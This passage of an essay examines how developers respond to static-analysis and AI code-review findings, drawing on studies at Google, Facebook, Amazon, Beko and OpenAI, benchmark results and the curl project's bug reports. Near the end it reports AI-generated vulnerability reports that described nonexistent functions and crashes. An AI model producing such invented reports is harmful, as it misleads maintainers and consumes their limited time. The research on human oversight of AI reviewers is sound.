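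In July 2023 Google gave AutoCommenter to a random half of its developers. The experiment found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time people actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed, though developers wrote code slightly faster. Google had hoped that automated comments would let reviewers concentrate on what the code does, but the measurements don't show whether reviewers found more bugs as a result. Everyone at the company had the tool by October 2023. Its makers acknowledged that recall "was not the primary focus".

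The model Google used in 2022 could read only around 200 lines at a time, so AutoCommenter's limits are weak evidence about current AI reviewers. Google has since started using Gemini, its general-purpose model, to review proposed changes to its Chrome browser. According to Windows Report's *Google Is Now Using Gemini AI to Review Chrome's Code*, Gemini comments on bugs, security risks, style and missing tests, and human reviewers remain in place.

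Google announced in April 2026 that AI generates about 75% of its new code, which engineers then review, as Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The share was about 25% in October 2024. Tricorder's feedback system relies on people knowing a change well enough to recognise a bad finding, which may be harder for an engineer who did not write the code.

AI can also triage warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial code outside Google, tested language models that judge whether a static analyser's findings are real. The best method was 93–94% accurate, enough to replace at least one round of human review. It can't recover bugs that the analyser missed, and developers may never see a real bug that it wrongly rejects. People could still write every fix in a project that used such a filter, but AI would determine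 which bugs they hear about.

### The same design at another company

Google has thousands of developers clicking on findings and a team that maintains the analysers, so its results may not apply elsewhere. Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis*, built a system on Tricorder's principles at a company with about 1,150 people in research and development. One of the researchers, Emma Söderberg of Lund University, had also worked on Tricorder. The group introduced seven analysers in stages over eight weeks and published 20,834 comments on 485 changes.

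The system helped its maintainers find and remove unpopular checks. They switched off 20 categories of finding, 16 of them because of "Not useful" clicks, and large bursts of complaints became less common afterwards. The clicks were most valuable once the system reached teams that the maintainers did not talk to every day.

However, the company's figures would have failed Google's 10% test if "resolved" counts as approval. Users pressed "Not useful" 571 times and marked 292 comments as resolved, which gives a not-useful rate of 66%, and the rate for each of the five analysers that received any clicks was far above 10%. Ljungberg and colleagues instead switched off a category when more than 5% of all its published comments drew a "Not useful" click. By that measure, which also counts comments that got no reaction, the overall rate was only 2.7%.

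In a small company, each person also has more influence over the result. Only 52 of the 407 people ever pressed "Not useful", and two of them apparently made about half of the clicks. They may have been the most careful reviewers or just the most irritated, but their clicks helped decide what everyone else saw. Others disagreed without ever pressing the button, including one developer who, in a follow-up survey, disagreed with 32 of 34 comments on a change.

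Clicks also understated developers' approval. One analyser, Flake8, received no clicks on 2,273 comments, yet developers appear to have acted on 163 of them. After removing duplicates, Ljungberg and colleagues estimate that developers used 9% of the findings across all the analysers. The figure was 28.9% for findings on lines the author had just changed and 5% for findings elsewhere. Unlike Google's review tool, theirs could not hide comments on unchanged lines. One developer agreed with every comment on a change but ignored them all because they concerned code that the change hadn't touched.

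## Facebook's Infer and the effect of when a warning appears

Google's engineers mostly ignored a dashboard of FindBugs warnings but responded to Tricorder's comments in code review. Facebook found a similar contrast with a single tool, Infer, so a change of analyser can't explain the difference there. Infer is a static analyser that looks for errors such as using a value without checking that it exists. Unlike most of Tricorder's analysers, it follows a problem from one function into others. In the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, it found a missing value that could pass through several function calls before causing a crash, and reported a 61-step path.

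### The overnight list and the review comment

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of delivering Infer's findings. The contrast dates from 2014, according to the slides for Infer co-creator Peter O'Hearn's talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

At first, Infer ran once a night over Facebook's whole Android code base. Its developers read the list of findings and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the programmers acted on almost none. The developers believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's findings were false, which would meet Coverity's target, so at least 16 of those they assigned were probably real bugs.

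The team then had Infer comment on proposed changes during code review, typically within 15 to 20 minutes. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were unchanged. This result refuted what O'Hearn called the "Report Only Failure List" (ROFL) assumption, that a tool only needs to give people a list of failures with few false positives (quoted in Magill, 2020, *Integration Challenges in Static Analysis and Verification*).

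The two approaches differed in more than timing. The overnight list covered old code as well as new, while the review comments normally covered only problems that the change had introduced. The comments also went to the person who wrote the change, while the listed findings went to whoever the Infer team picked. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large gap, even with so few findings on the list, but the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of the code covered and the person notified.

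The age of the code may account for much of the gap. Ljungberg and colleagues put all their findings into code review, and developers still used a much smaller share of those on unchanged lines than of those on changed lines. A better test at Facebook would have included only newly introduced bugs and randomly assigned each author to hear about them during review or the next morning.

Facebook's programmers, who were less surprised by the result than the Infer team, offered two explanations. One was that a programmer who is busy with something else has to put that work aside and remember how the old code works. During review, the author is already thinking about the code and expects to discuss it. Reporting bugs during review only works if the tool is fast, because an author who waits an hour for a comment may have moved on.

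The other explanation was that the right person is hard to find. Whoever wrote the faulty code may have left the company, and someone else who knows the code may have no current reason to work on it. A comment on a new change usually reaches the person who just caused the problem.

Both explanations are the programmers' own impressions, but they matter for human control. Someone with the code fresh in mind can better judge a finding, so moving the comments may have improved people's decisions as well as making them respond more often.

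### Security findings go to a specialist

Facebook handles security findings differently. Its tool Zoncolan traces data from untrusted sources, such as a form that a user fills in, to sensitive parts of the website's code. Missing a flaw there can be very costly, so Facebook tolerates more false positives and sends each finding by one of three routes:

- If a category of finding is very reliable, Zoncolan comments directly on the proposed change and explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw.
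- Less certain findings go to the security engineer on call, who checks them, can block the change and helps the author to write a safe version.
- The rest go onto a list that security engineers search and triage. They ask product teams to fix the real problems and ask Zoncolan's developers to correct the false positives.

In one six-month period, Zoncolan's checks on proposed changes prevented 211 severe security bugs, and its list revealed another 122, more than a third of the total. A list had failed for Infer, but Zoncolan's had readers whose job was to go through it. Engineers acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings. That figure isn't comparable with Infer's 70%, because acting on a finding from the list could mean asking another team for a fix.

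On the second route, a specialist on call judges whether the finding is real and the author writes the repair. An author without security training doesn't have to guess whether the tool is right, and can't dismiss a real flaw to save time. The specialist has the skill and authority that meaningful oversight needs, though Distefano and colleagues note that their time is limited. Skipping the specialist for the most reliable categories of finding saves some of that time, but it leaves the author and an ordinary reviewer to notice when Zoncolan is wrong.

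### What a high fix rate proves

Infer's 70% fix rate doesn't show whether developers judged the findings or just complied with them so that they could merge their changes.

In *RacerD*, Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) examine what a fix rate can show. RacerD is a part of Infer that looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one of them changes it. Developers fixed 50% of its findings before merging the relevant change. They often had good reasons to leave the others. Some planned to fix them in a later change, and some found that the cause was in another team's code.

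To estimate how often this happens, Blackshear and colleagues looked at a checker that flags values a program stores but never uses. In theory it produces no false positives, yet its fix rate was only 70%. They concluded that at least 30% of findings go unfixed for reasons other than being false. They subtracted that 30% from the 50% of RacerD findings that went unfixed, and guessed that about 20% of RacerD's findings were false positives, which fitted the ignored findings they had sampled.

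That calculation assumes that developers never "fix" a false finding. Suppose instead that they fix 70% of the real findings and a fraction c of the false ones. If p is RacerD's precision, then

0.7p + c(1 − p) = 0.5.

| Share of false findings that developers "fix" | Precision that gives a 50% fix rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |

The first row implies 29% false positives, not 20%, because it applies the 30% loss only to real findings. The last row describes a poor tool whose users often act on its false warnings. Nothing suggests that RacerD was this bad, but its fix rate would have been the same if it were.

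A fix also might not change how the program runs. Developers dealt with more than 2,500 of RacerD's findings in six months, and in hundreds of cases they only added annotations recording their assumptions about which parts of the program run at the same time. This is the right response if the code is safe, but a programmer could also add an annotation just to get rid of the warning. Sometimes neither the code's author nor its reviewer could tell whether a finding was real, even after hours of inspection, and they had to make a judgement call.

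Ignoring a finding is also harder in code review. A programmer may be able to skip an item on an overnight list without anyone noticing, but a reviewer can see an unanswered comment on a change that needs approval. Developers merged many changes without fixing the findings, so Infer's comments evidently didn't block them. To measure how often developers comply anyway, a company could add a few findings it knows are false and count how many of them developers "fix".

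### What Amazon measured instead

Fix rate also favours rules that are easy to follow. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues give two examples from Amazon, whose tool CodeGuru Reviewer comments on changed lines during code review. Developers usually remove a password written directly into the code, because it is fairly easy to remove and there is almost never a reason to keep it. They are less likely to replace a weak encryption method straight away, because other programs may depend on it. But a developer who keeps the weak method may remember the warning and choose a stronger method for the next project, which the fix rate doesn't record.

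Luo and colleagues therefore counted true negatives, meaning changes to the kind of code a rule covers that comply with the rule. They chose five rules and followed each developer for up to 12 months after a rule first flagged that developer's code.

One rule flags code that opens a stream of files and never closes it. Of the 246 developers who received this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem before merging. Only 62 later worked on similar code, and 48 of them wrote compliant code without a warning. The other 14 received a warning, and four of them (29%) fixed the problem. The fix rate had fallen, although 52 of the 62 developers ended up with compliant code.

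The fix rate fell because most of the developers who accepted the rule no longer triggered it. Luo and colleagues report that the long-term fix rate settled at around 20% for all five rules, so it couldn't be used to distinguish good rules from bad ones. They could distinguish them using true negatives, which are cases where developers wrote code that complied with the rule. After receiving their first finding, about half of the developers wrote compliant code for three of the rules, compared with about 10% for a rule about checking who owns a storage location.

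This is only weak evidence of learning. The study included only developers who had made a mistake, and some would have avoided it the next time without a warning. Luo and colleagues had no unwarned group, and they don't present their results as statistically significant. A true negative also doesn't show whether a developer understands a rule or follows it out of habit.

### Letting the tool propose the fix

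Facebook also built tools that write repairs. *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes SapFix, which writes repairs for crashes found by an automated testing tool. SapFix may undo the change that caused a crash, adapt an earlier human repair or try small edits until one works. It tests the result and sends it to an engineer, who decides whether to use it. Engineers accepted some of these repairs, but Facebook did not say what share.

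Another tool, Getafix, learns from programmers' past repairs and suggests similar ones beside Infer's warnings. Bader, Scott and colleagues (*Getafix*, 2019) studied about 250 warnings about missing values that developers had dealt with after seeing a suggested fix. Developers accepted the suggestion in 42% of cases, wrote an equivalent fix in 9%, and deleted the code that had caused the warning in 10%. In another 10%, they added an assertion, a line stating that the value is always present, which stops the warning.

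These developers clearly weren't accepting every suggestion, though the 250 cases exclude warnings that developers ignored. The Getafix team had withheld suggestions that add assertions, partly to avoid encouraging people to silence Infer's warnings.

Before showing a fix, Getafix reruns Infer to check that the warning has gone, but this doesn't show that the program now does the right thing. Getafix may suggest that a function stop early when a value is missing. In the billing example, that would prevent the crash but leave the customer without a bill. Bader and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on a human reviewer to notice such fixes.

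Suggested fixes made developers somewhat more likely to respond to warnings. Facebook's *Getafix* blog post reports that fix rates rose from 56% to 62% for one kind of warning and from 51% to 59% for another.

Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, later reversed the detection-only arrangement by having AI write fixes for problems that human reviewers found. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which the engineer who wrote the change decides whether to apply the AI's fix. In late 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials comparing reviews with and without these fixes.

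In the first trial, reviewers could see each patch below the comment that prompted it. They spent 6.7% more time looking at changes, and changes stayed in review 5.5% longer. Engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's code before approving the change. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and kept them visible to authors. In the second trial, the increases were 1.2% and 0.4%, neither statistically significant.

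Code authors applied AI patches for about 11% of the comments that called for a code change in both trials. A model that Meta trained on its own code reviews raised this to 19.75% in early 2025, and authors applied 28.74% of the patches they were shown. AI has improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

Meta called these "safety trials", but they measured delay and not defects. The extra time in the first trial may have been wasted or spent catching bad patches. Maddila and colleagues argue that fixing the code is the author's job and that experienced reviewers already have too much to do. That division of work is reasonable, but it means one fewer person examines each patch when the AI proposes it.

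### Why placement mattered more than who wrote the fix

Programmers wrote the fixes in both of Infer's early deployments, so a detection-only rule would have permitted both the overnight list, which they ignored, and the review comments, most of which they acted on. Adding Getafix's suggestions to warnings already in code review raised the fix rate by only six to eight percentage points. The move from the overnight list to code review came with a much larger increase, though the two comparisons involve different warnings and the move also changed which bugs people saw. In Meta's trials, AI wrote the patches both times, and reviewers behaved differently when the patches were collapsed.

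Whoever decides where a finding appears therefore strongly influences whether anyone examines it. At Facebook, the teams that built the tools decided this, while the programmers who received the findings kept the formal right to ignore them.

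## Experiments with people who review code alongside AI

Google, Facebook and Amazon could track how developers responded to findings, but not how carefully they checked unflagged code, because nobody knew which bugs it contained. Researchers can measure this by planting bugs in a program and counting how many each reviewer finds with and without an AI's comments.

### A trial with 48 planted problems

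Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience, all but one of them working professionally. The developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 of these programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The rest made it do the wrong thing, such as converting numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

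Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

- No AI: the developer wrote a review from scratch.
- GPT-4's review: the developer started from comments that GPT-4 had written and could delete, reword or add to them.
- Complete review: the developer started from comments that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote these themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them and told developers that an AI had generated them.

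The researchers compared 24 reviews from each condition.

| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually all |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very few more. Their final reviews were longer, but mostly because of minor points. Two outside developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other problems that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only loosely, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 may mean little. But the AI's help clearly didn't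 lead people to more of the serious problems.

Using AI didn't save developers time either. Even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI slows reviewers down.

Reviewers were about equally confident in every condition, although one group found about twice as many planted problems as the others. A reviewer's confidence is evidently a poor guide to how much they have missed.

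On average, GPT-4 reported 8.8 problems per review, and developers kept 7.1 of them. Tufano and colleagues take this to mean that the developers considered most of the comments valid. That judgment may have been right, but developers could also have kept as many without checking them. The experiment included no deliberately false comments, so it can't show how often reviewers would have rejected one.

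### How comments steer attention

Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the places it had named. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in every condition, but developers working without AI commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Developers with GPT-4's help raised about 4.7 problems of their own per review, not counting the comments they kept from GPT-4, compared with 7.7 for those without AI. Part of that drop is harmless, since GPT-4 had already named some of the problems they would have found.

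GPT-4 only detected problems here, and the developers could delete any of its comments and look anywhere they liked. Its comments still influenced where they looked, so AI can affect human control of a review without writing any of the code.

Shared AI comments also make a second reviewer less useful. Two people who each find half the bugs in a change will find 75% between them if they search independently, but only 50% if they both start from the same comments and find the same half.

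Something similar may happen when people review scientific papers. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect a narrower range if reading the same critique led people to notice the same things.

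Like AI, file order and earlier comments can steer reviewers' attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 people reviewed the same files in different orders and were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another, by Spadini and others, 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier comments on it. The comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Steering attention can therefore be useful when it directs people to bugs they tend to miss.

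Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, measured attention by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which participants saw the label on which passage. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. However, their eye movements, which tend to be shorter when people read closely, didn't change in length. The result is good evidence that labelling code as AI-generated attracts attention, but the researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found, so it doesn't show that the extra attention catches bugs.

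All these experiments used short tasks and code that participants had probably never seen. Maintainers who know their code well may be harder to steer. Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews per condition, so they could also have missed modest benefits from the AI.

### CriticGPT and the cost of a longer list

OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if the raters notice mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to help the people who rate ChatGPT's code by pointing out bugs.

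To train it, OpenAI needed code with known bugs, which it got through a process it called tampering:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor checks that the bug is hard to find. An existing critic model should miss it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code. The contractor rates them on whether they caught the bug, whether they invented others, and how useful they were overall.
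4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and OpenAI trains the critic to write critiques that the second model scores highly.

A planted bug gives the contractor something definite to check for. Without one, they might not notice when a fluent critique misses the main problem.

The researchers found that a critique with more comments was more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

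predicted rating + λ × number of comments.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 3.0, while another has five comments and a rating of 2.4. Each comment adds λ to a critique's score. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer one does, 3.9 to 3.6. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how many doubtful claims people have to check. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for OpenAI's raters.

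CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone did. As in Tufano's experiment, people mostly filtered the AI's list. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. This gives people real control over which findings count as bugs, but does little to catch the bugs the AI misses.

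In another test, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critiques gave "flawless" answers ratings that low 6% of the time. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the critic picking out answers that deserved another look, and how much came from its critiques persuading people to lower the ratings.

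CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It reviewed short pieces of code, most of its training bugs were artificial, and its makers thought it still reported nonexistent bugs quite often. But the trade-off it showed between catching more bugs and avoiding false alarms remains relevant. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that using three AI reviewers instead of one caught more key bugs but also raised more false alarms. Adding an AI step to validate the comments made the three-reviewer system work much better overall, though any such filter can also hide real bugs.

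A longer list of AI comments can also miss most of what people care about. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but raised only 10% of the issues that people raised. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested another AI reviewer on code with known security flaws. It often missed critical flaws and commented mainly on style and typos. Newer models do much better on serious bugs.

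### AI comments on real changes at Beko

Beko, a home appliance company, introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4 in November 2023. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied 4,335 pull requests from three Beko software projects, including 1,568 from after the tool arrived. From May 2024, Beko required pull request authors to record what they had done about each comment. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and didn't act on the other 26.2%.

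The 73.8% may overstate how often developers followed the advice. It works out to about 1,040 comments marked "resolved", but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits, or saved sets of changes, that followed comments from the AI or a human reviewer. One commit can address several comments, but the researchers acknowledge that some developers may have used that label for suggestions they hadn't followed. The share varied from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

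Other studies suggest that developers often don't act on AI comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60–70% of comments from language models stayed unresolved. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an open-source study in which developers rejected most comments from AI agents. Beko's compulsory labels may explain part of the difference, since authors must choose one before merging a change.

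Pull requests at Beko took longer to close after the tool arrived, but the projects differed:

| | Average time to close, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

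Longer closing times could mean that authors were fixing real problems or working through useless comments. The study had no comparison group, and much of its data came from the summer, when many staff were on holiday.

Project 2 is the most interesting for human control. Its pull requests closed in half the time, and human reviewers wrote almost 80% fewer comments. The AI may have been catching what reviewers used to catch, or reviewers may have stopped looking. Comments would fall either way, and Cihan and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs got through.

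One of the 22 employees who answered a survey about the tool did worry about the second possibility, that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Most respondents thought the tool had slightly improved the code. Their complaints included suggestions outside the scope of the task, false reports of mistakes, and a new round of comments after every fix.

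### What current agents still miss

GPT-4 is a weak guide to what AI reviewers can find today. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI reviewers on CRBugBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. It contains 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. An AI agent gets a copy of the project, which it can search and run, and lists its findings in order of severity.

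The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and listed the bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so 47.7% of the time five months earlier, so even these figures will soon be out of date.

| | Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
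| Both, if people review as before | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The human figures follow from how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs, so they don't measure how well people review code. The 82.1% is a calculation that assumes people who can see the agent's findings will still catch everything they caught without them. Tufano's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. If reviewers only checked the agent's list, the combined rate would be at most 71.9%. People add about ten percentage points to the detection rate, but only if they keep searching where the agent flagged nothing.

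Agents and people tended to catch different bugs. Agents did relatively well on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people were much better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. This is roughly the reverse of Tufano's result, in which GPT-4 mostly added minor points. People who learned from older tools to treat AI comments as trivial may now be underestimating them.

The agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of work, and changes meant to fix another bug. They also missed more of the bugs that can't be recognised from the changed lines alone. On 800 further changes from two large private code bases at one company, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those code bases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Knowledge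 of the project is likely to help most with bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines, so a maintainer's own search is especially valuable for finding them.

Agents usually commented on the file that contained the bug. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 92% of its reviews but diagnosed the bug in only 75%. So in roughly one review in six, a person would have received a comment about the right file but the wrong problem. That comment could lead them to the bug, or leave them satisfied that they had dealt with the file.

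Agents also accepted programmers' descriptions of their own code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both described its intended behavior. A human reviewer reads the same description, so the agent's approval would have been misleading confirmation.

CRBugBench doesn't measure how often agents raise false alarms. Every change in it contains a bug, whereas most changes in an ordinary project contain no serious one. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change, which would take an hour and a half to check at 15 minutes each. Some findings that didn't match a recorded bug may still have been real problems, so the benchmark can't show how much of that time would be wasted.

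### Direct tests of automation bias

Few experiments on code review have tested whether people follow bad advice. The closest is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. Some of the revisions were incorrect. The researchers also varied the code's complexity and whether the suggestion was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

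Participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex. Labeling a suggestion as coming from AI had no statistically supported effect, so it may not make people more careful. The experiment tested proposed fixes, which an AI that only finds bugs would not write, but its bug reports raise a similar problem if they advise people on what to change. People are most likely to need that advice when the code is hard to follow, which is also when they are worse at judging the advice.

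In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject nine small code changes after GPT-4o had recommended a decision. For each change, participants saw the recommendation alone, with GPT-4o's reasons, or with its reasons and detailed notes on particular lines. They agreed with GPT-4o most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the reasons without the notes, but reported the most trust when they saw the notes too.

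Fuller explanations may have given participants more to question, as Gao and colleagues suggest. But agreeing with the AI isn't automation bias if the AI is right, and every change came with a recommendation, so the study can't show how many decisions the AI altered. When participants saw only the recommendation, they often made the decision it recommended, but none gave agreement with the AI as a reason. They may have reached those decisions independently, but if they hadn't, asking for written reasons would not have revealed it.

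The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment outside programming in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A code review system creates the same incentive if reviewers can accept a finding with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

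Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among experienced maintainers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. Gao and colleagues also recruited online, and only about half of their participants worked as software developers.

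In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they were often concerned that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had found ways to cope with other serious problems, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but offered no helpful strategy for this one. Another 2026 paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future experiments.

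### Reviewing the code before seeing the comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review a change themselves before looking at the AI's comments. The AI then can't influence the first search, and a project team can see what its reviewers find unaided. The researchers didn't test this order, and they accept that it wouldn't save time, because people would still do a full review.

Developers may not choose to review code on their own before seeing the AI's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two AI assistants at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented its review at the start and one that responded when asked. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A project that wants reviewers to search independently would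 probably have to hide the AI's comments until reviewers have submitted their own.

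## curl and AI bug reports that arrive faster than people can check them

In those experiments, each developer had a few pieces of code to review and a limited list of comments. Open-source maintainers can't control how many bug reports they get, because anyone can send one. curl, a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet, is among the best-documented cases because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures. curl has billions of installations, but the security team that handles its vulnerability reports (reports of bugs an attacker could exploit) had only seven members in September 2025.

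curl has no detection-only rule, and its maintainers accept good patches that people wrote with AI. But the reports they receive rarely contain a fix, so AI usually finds the suspected problem and people do the rest. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes the process. The team decides whether a report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or no problem at all. If it is a vulnerability, they grade it low, medium, high or critical, write a fix and publish an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

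### Invented reports and the end of the bug bounty

From April 2019, curl paid rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and his earlier posts about the programme describe its decline. Of the first 477 reports, 15.4% described vulnerabilities, 19.4% described ordinary bugs and 65.3% described neither. The team could dismiss most of the bad reports in minutes, but long, well-argued ones took much longer to disprove.

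Language models made bug reports easy to produce. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one that described a faulty function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. By July 2025, invented AI reports, which he calls "slop", made up about 20% of submissions. Checking a report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours combined. Fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities, so by that estimate the team spent at least 30 hours checking reports for each one it confirmed. Some members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

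curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, but went back in March because the move had been a mistake, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again*.

Invented reports became rare that spring. Ending the reward payments may have helped, but better AI models probably did too, because accurate AI-assisted reports were arriving more often than ever. In Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, confirm the same trend.

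### Over 400 findings from two researchers

AI was already producing good reports while the invented ones were still arriving. In September 2025, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl more than 200 suspected problems he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. He later sent lists of 47 and 158 more. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent about 20, bringing the total to over 400.

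curl's developers already ran Coverity and several other analysers, and dealt with every warning. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) suggests that the new tools found so much because they could read all the source code. Older analysers examine only the code included in a particular build, and nobody can build curl in every combination of operating system and optional library. The AI tools also compared code with its comments and with the rules of network protocols. One finding showed that curl's code for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, failed to mark a special byte as the protocol requires. The same ability caused errors when a comment was out of date.

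The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the first list. Few of the other findings were completely false, but many were minor problems the maintainers didn't think worth fixing, or points on which they disagreed. If each fix answered one finding, about three quarters of the findings were effective false positives by Google's definition, far above Tricorder's limit. Stenberg was still delighted, and said even the findings they dismissed often contained some insight.

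Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of this work in a couple of days. If they did nothing else for two eight-hour days, they spent about ten minutes on each finding. They knew the code well, could question the researcher who had sent the list, and felt free to reject most of it. This is good evidence that people controlled what counted as a defect, though nobody has checked a sample of their rejections.

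They had less control over which code the tools scanned. In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers reports that one analyser he tried silently skipped any folder named "tests", and another scanned only what it identified as a project's main application. Severity ratings were "all over the place". Rogers would rather have more false positives than miss real bugs, but that preference is easier for someone who sends findings than for a volunteer who has to check them.

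### Accurate reports, and many more of them

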